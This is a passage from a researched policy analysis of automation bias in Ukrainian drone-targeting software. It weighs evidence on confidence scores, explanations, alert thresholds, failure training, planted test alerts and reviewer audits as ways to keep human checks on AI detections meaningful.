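Results elsewhere are also mixed. In a mammogram experiment, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed fewer cancers when they used the machine's cues to confirm their own search than when the cues appeared automatically. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three measures meant to make people think before accepting the AI's advice all failed. Time pressure is another difficulty. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that hurried people answered significantly faster when they saw the AI's answer first.

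Vezha analysts would find it hard to judge a feed before the software does, because an analyst with thirty feeds often looks at one only when an alert flashes. The software could still hide its label until the analyst has named the object. The analysts James Andreasen describes may already work without seeing the label first, since they classify each object themselves, but he doesn't say whether they can see it. An FPV pilot could judge more independently by saying what is on the screen before opening the Delta record. No public source describes either practice as a Ukrainian rule.

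### Confidence scores and known weaknesses

Pilots should be able to use low confidence scores to identify which detection boxes need a second look. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested a simple confidence rating with 131 students, who chose uncrewed vehicles for 200 simulated missions. An automated aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time. About half the students also saw its recommendations labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

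The labels brought no overall improvement. Students rejected more of the low-confidence advice, both good and bad. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a confidence display made pilots less prone to automation bias when dealing with ice on their aircraft. But a common strategy in that study was to reject every low-confidence recommendation, including the correct ones.

Merlin Hipp's display and the Saker Scout drone both estimate confidence, but public accounts of Vezha don't mention a score.

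Commanders can also tell crews beforehand how the software tends to fail. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people search sonar images for naval mines while software drew a rectangle around anything it identified as a mine. The software had two settings, one with twice as many false alarms as the other, and half the participants knew the rate for each. Participants who didn't know the rates were more willing to report a mine when the software raised more false alarms, while the informed participants' willingness hardly changed. The informed group also trusted the software more, but was no better at telling mines from harmless objects.

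This kind of briefing takes no time during a mission, but the Ukrainian ministry would need to know the false-alarm rate and share it with the units. There is no public evidence that it does either.

### Explanations

Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the ministry's A1 centre, told UNITED24 Media that explainable AI is "essential" because it lets a system justify the action it proposes. He didn't say what a crew would see on the screen. In the same article, Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, said AI detects a target and recommends engaging it.

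A detection needs a different kind of explanation from a recommendation to attack. To explain a detection, the software might highlight the pixels that look like a gun barrel, so the analyst can check whether they actually show a branch. A recommendation to attack might be based on the target's priority and the nearest available drone. That reasoning could be sound even if the target were a decoy.

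According to *AI Watchdog*, across five studies with 731 people, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out unaided. Highlighting a gun barrel in a clear picture might meet this condition. A message that an object "matches known vehicle patterns" gives the analyst nothing to check, and it may do harm because explanations can make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

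Tatasciore and colleagues had better results with fuller explanations. When the aid showed how it had calculated the effect of fog and other conditions on each vehicle, students used its advice more accurately and made correct decisions faster. In two earlier experiments by members of the same team, though, explanations helped people accept good advice more than they helped them reject bad advice. In another study that Tatasciore and colleagues cite, people given more explanation became worse at telling good advice from bad. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) found that telling people why software had highlighted a ship as hostile made little difference to how well they did.

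Tsvyok's statement is therefore best read as an aim. Whether explanations would help Ukrainian crews depends on how the explanations are designed, and A1 has not published any trials of them.

### Fewer alerts to check

Developers can also reduce false alerts by raising the threshold for showing a mark, but the system then misses more targets. In the mine experiment, the stricter setting missed 11 of 50 mines and raised 6 false alarms on 50 empty images, while the looser setting missed 5 mines and raised 12 false alarms.

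That trade-off is worthwhile when half the images contain a mine, but not when targets are rare. In the invented quiet sector, where 10 clips in 1,000 show a vehicle, the same change would find about one more vehicle and add about 119 false alerts. In the busy sector, where 100 clips in 1,000 show a vehicle, it would find 12 more and add 108 false alerts, so a single threshold for the whole front would suit few units.

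Where the threshold is set can also influence the person's answer. In *Who Goes First?*, the AI flagged findings when it was at least 60% confident. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that threshold and 20% of those just below it, although the AI's confidence was nearly the same.

Removing duplicates saves time with less risk. If five cameras flag the same truck, an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each alert needs two and a half minutes. Merging the alerts into one cuts that to 30 seconds. The software must not merge two trucks into one, and it should keep all five pictures, because a second angle may expose a decoy. Nothing published shows whether Delta's Target Hub does this.

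The Cipher Brief recommends automatically removing duplicates in Delta and Avengers, using tiered queues, and limiting how many priority alerts one person can receive in a given time. It doesn't propose a specific limit or cite a trial. In the earlier example of an assault setting off 20 alerts in five minutes, a cap of ten would give the officer 30 seconds for each, but somebody else would have to take the other ten. Another command post could open the same Vezha stream and help. If nobody is free, the cap would reduce hurried approvals but cause some targets to be missed.

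### Practising on failures

Warning people that software makes mistakes is a weak form of training. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 British adults to judge an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Some first saw examples in which the AI's confidence was high and others saw examples in which it was low, but this made no difference to their trust. Learning that a slight blur or rotation of the image could change the AI's answer had a small effect on some measures. The particular cases people then judged mattered more.

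Even so, their trust didn't become more accurate over the 15 cases. The participants didn't know which assessments were right. People would probably learn more from practice if an instructor revealed the answers, although this experiment didn't test that.

A drone crew could do such training in a simulated shift, using recorded video in which the software has marked a puddle, a wreck and a Ukrainian truck alongside real Russian vehicles. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had little practice at recognising false alarms. The Cipher Brief proposes including AI failures in wargames. A short-staffed brigade would have to find time for the training, but the training would not slow the crew during a strike. Heorhii Volkov's warnings about trees and puddles suggest that some Ukrainian commanders already pass on such lessons, but no published course shows how widely crews practise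 them.

### Test images in the live feed

Airports test their baggage screeners during real work. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb onto the scans of some passengers' bags, then tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these images to retrain and pass an exam before they return to screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At the European airport studied in the paper, screeners caught 88% of the projected threats.

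That figure may overstate how well the screeners perform, because they judged about a third of the images unrealistic in some way. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. A fake truck that floats above a road would be just as poor a test of a drone analyst.

Test images can also improve the search itself. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for letters that rarely appeared. In one experiment, adding test displays with known targets, followed by feedback, raised the share of rare targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant rise in false alarms. But when students searched for both T and O and the test displays only ever contained one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Tests that showed only tanks in open fields would probably do little to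 help an analyst spot a truck under a net.

Airport tests measure missed threats. A Ukrainian command post would also need to plant false alerts, such as an AI detection box around a known wreck, to see whether analysts reject them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in this way for people who supervise AI agents.

Twelve tests a shift at ten seconds each would take two minutes, though a test could arrive at a bad moment. Unlike at airports, there is also a danger that if an analyst accepts a planted truck and it reaches the Delta map, a crew may attack whatever is at those coordinates. To prevent this, the software would have to reveal the test before the analyst could publish the object. The ministry could take test images from the frames it uses to train Avengers, but no public source reports that it tests analysts this way.

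### What an approval rate can't show

Delta keeps the handle of whoever reports an object. If it also logs the alerts that people reject, commanders could calculate each reviewer's override rate, the share of alerts the reviewer rejects or corrects. The Cipher Brief proposes regular audits of this rate and recommends that commanders treat near-total approval under heavy load as a warning.

Suppose a reviewer approves 980 of 1,000 alerts. He may be careless, or 98% of the alerts may be right. This invented example compares a careful reviewer, who catches every false alert, with careless ones, who reject 2% of alerts at random:

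| | Careful reviewer, 98% of alerts right | Careless reviewer, 98% of alerts right | Careless reviewer, 80% of alerts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts approved | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| False alerts approved | 0 | about 20 | 196 |
| Planted false alerts caught, out of 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Auditors can identify careless reviewers by planting false alerts among the ordinary ones. They should also plant some real targets, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Fifty tests give only a rough estimate, since a reviewer who catches all 50 planted false alerts could still be missing about one false alert in 20. The tests also don't measure how many real mistakes are getting through. To estimate that, a second team would have to re-examine a random sample of the ordinary alerts, with more time and, where possible, later footage from another angle.

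A rise in approvals when officers are busy could also mean either that they are checking less carefully or that a larger share of the alerts are right. Alerts tend to come faster when many Russian vehicles are moving, which is also when they are more likely to be right, so a careful officer would approve more of them. Setting a quota of rejections would not help, because officers could meet it by rejecting good alerts.

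*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also suggests tracking the time spent on each review. If it falls while the approval rate stays the same, the reviewer may be paying less attention, or may have become faster with practice. A commander could respond to the drop by planting more test alerts. All of this auditing can be done after the shift, so only the planted alerts take up the reviewer's time.

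### What Ukraine has promised

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding statement from 2023, urges states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Ukraine said in a 2025 submission to the United Nations that it had endorsed the declaration.

A UN group of government experts is also working on rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". States cannot sign a provisional text, but Ukraine did sign a different declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed it, including Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign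 declaration on military use of AI*.

Ukraine has therefore accepted the principle, but has published no order, course or test result that shows how its forces apply it. A training clause is also easy to satisfy without changing how people behave. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) makes this point about the EU's AI Act, which has a similar requirement but exempts military systems. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that someone has heard about automation bias, but needs an experiment to find out whether that person notices wrong outputs and overrides them.

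### The targets that a slower check loses

The main objection to extra checks is that targets escape while people make them. Hiding detection boxes until an analyst has searched alone could also lose some of their benefit. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searching for a letter found more targets with a detector's boxes than without them, even when only half the boxes were correct.

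Suppose an extra look stops half the false alerts, but 3% of real targets escape during it. If 80 of 100 alerts are right, it prevents ten mistaken strikes and loses two or three real targets. If 98 are right, it prevents one mistaken strike and loses about three real targets. A commander might accept losing three targets to prevent one mistaken strike when Ukrainian vehicles are nearby, but not when the strike would probably hit a puddle and the lost targets would probably be howitzers.

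Several measures add no time to the decision itself. Developers can adjust thresholds and merge duplicate alerts in advance, commanders can brief crews on false-alarm rates and rehearse failures before a shift, and auditors can re-examine alerts after the shift. Other measures take time while the target may be moving, such as having crews make their own judgment first, read an explanation or answer a test alert. Crews can save these for stationary targets or do them while the attack drone is still on its way.
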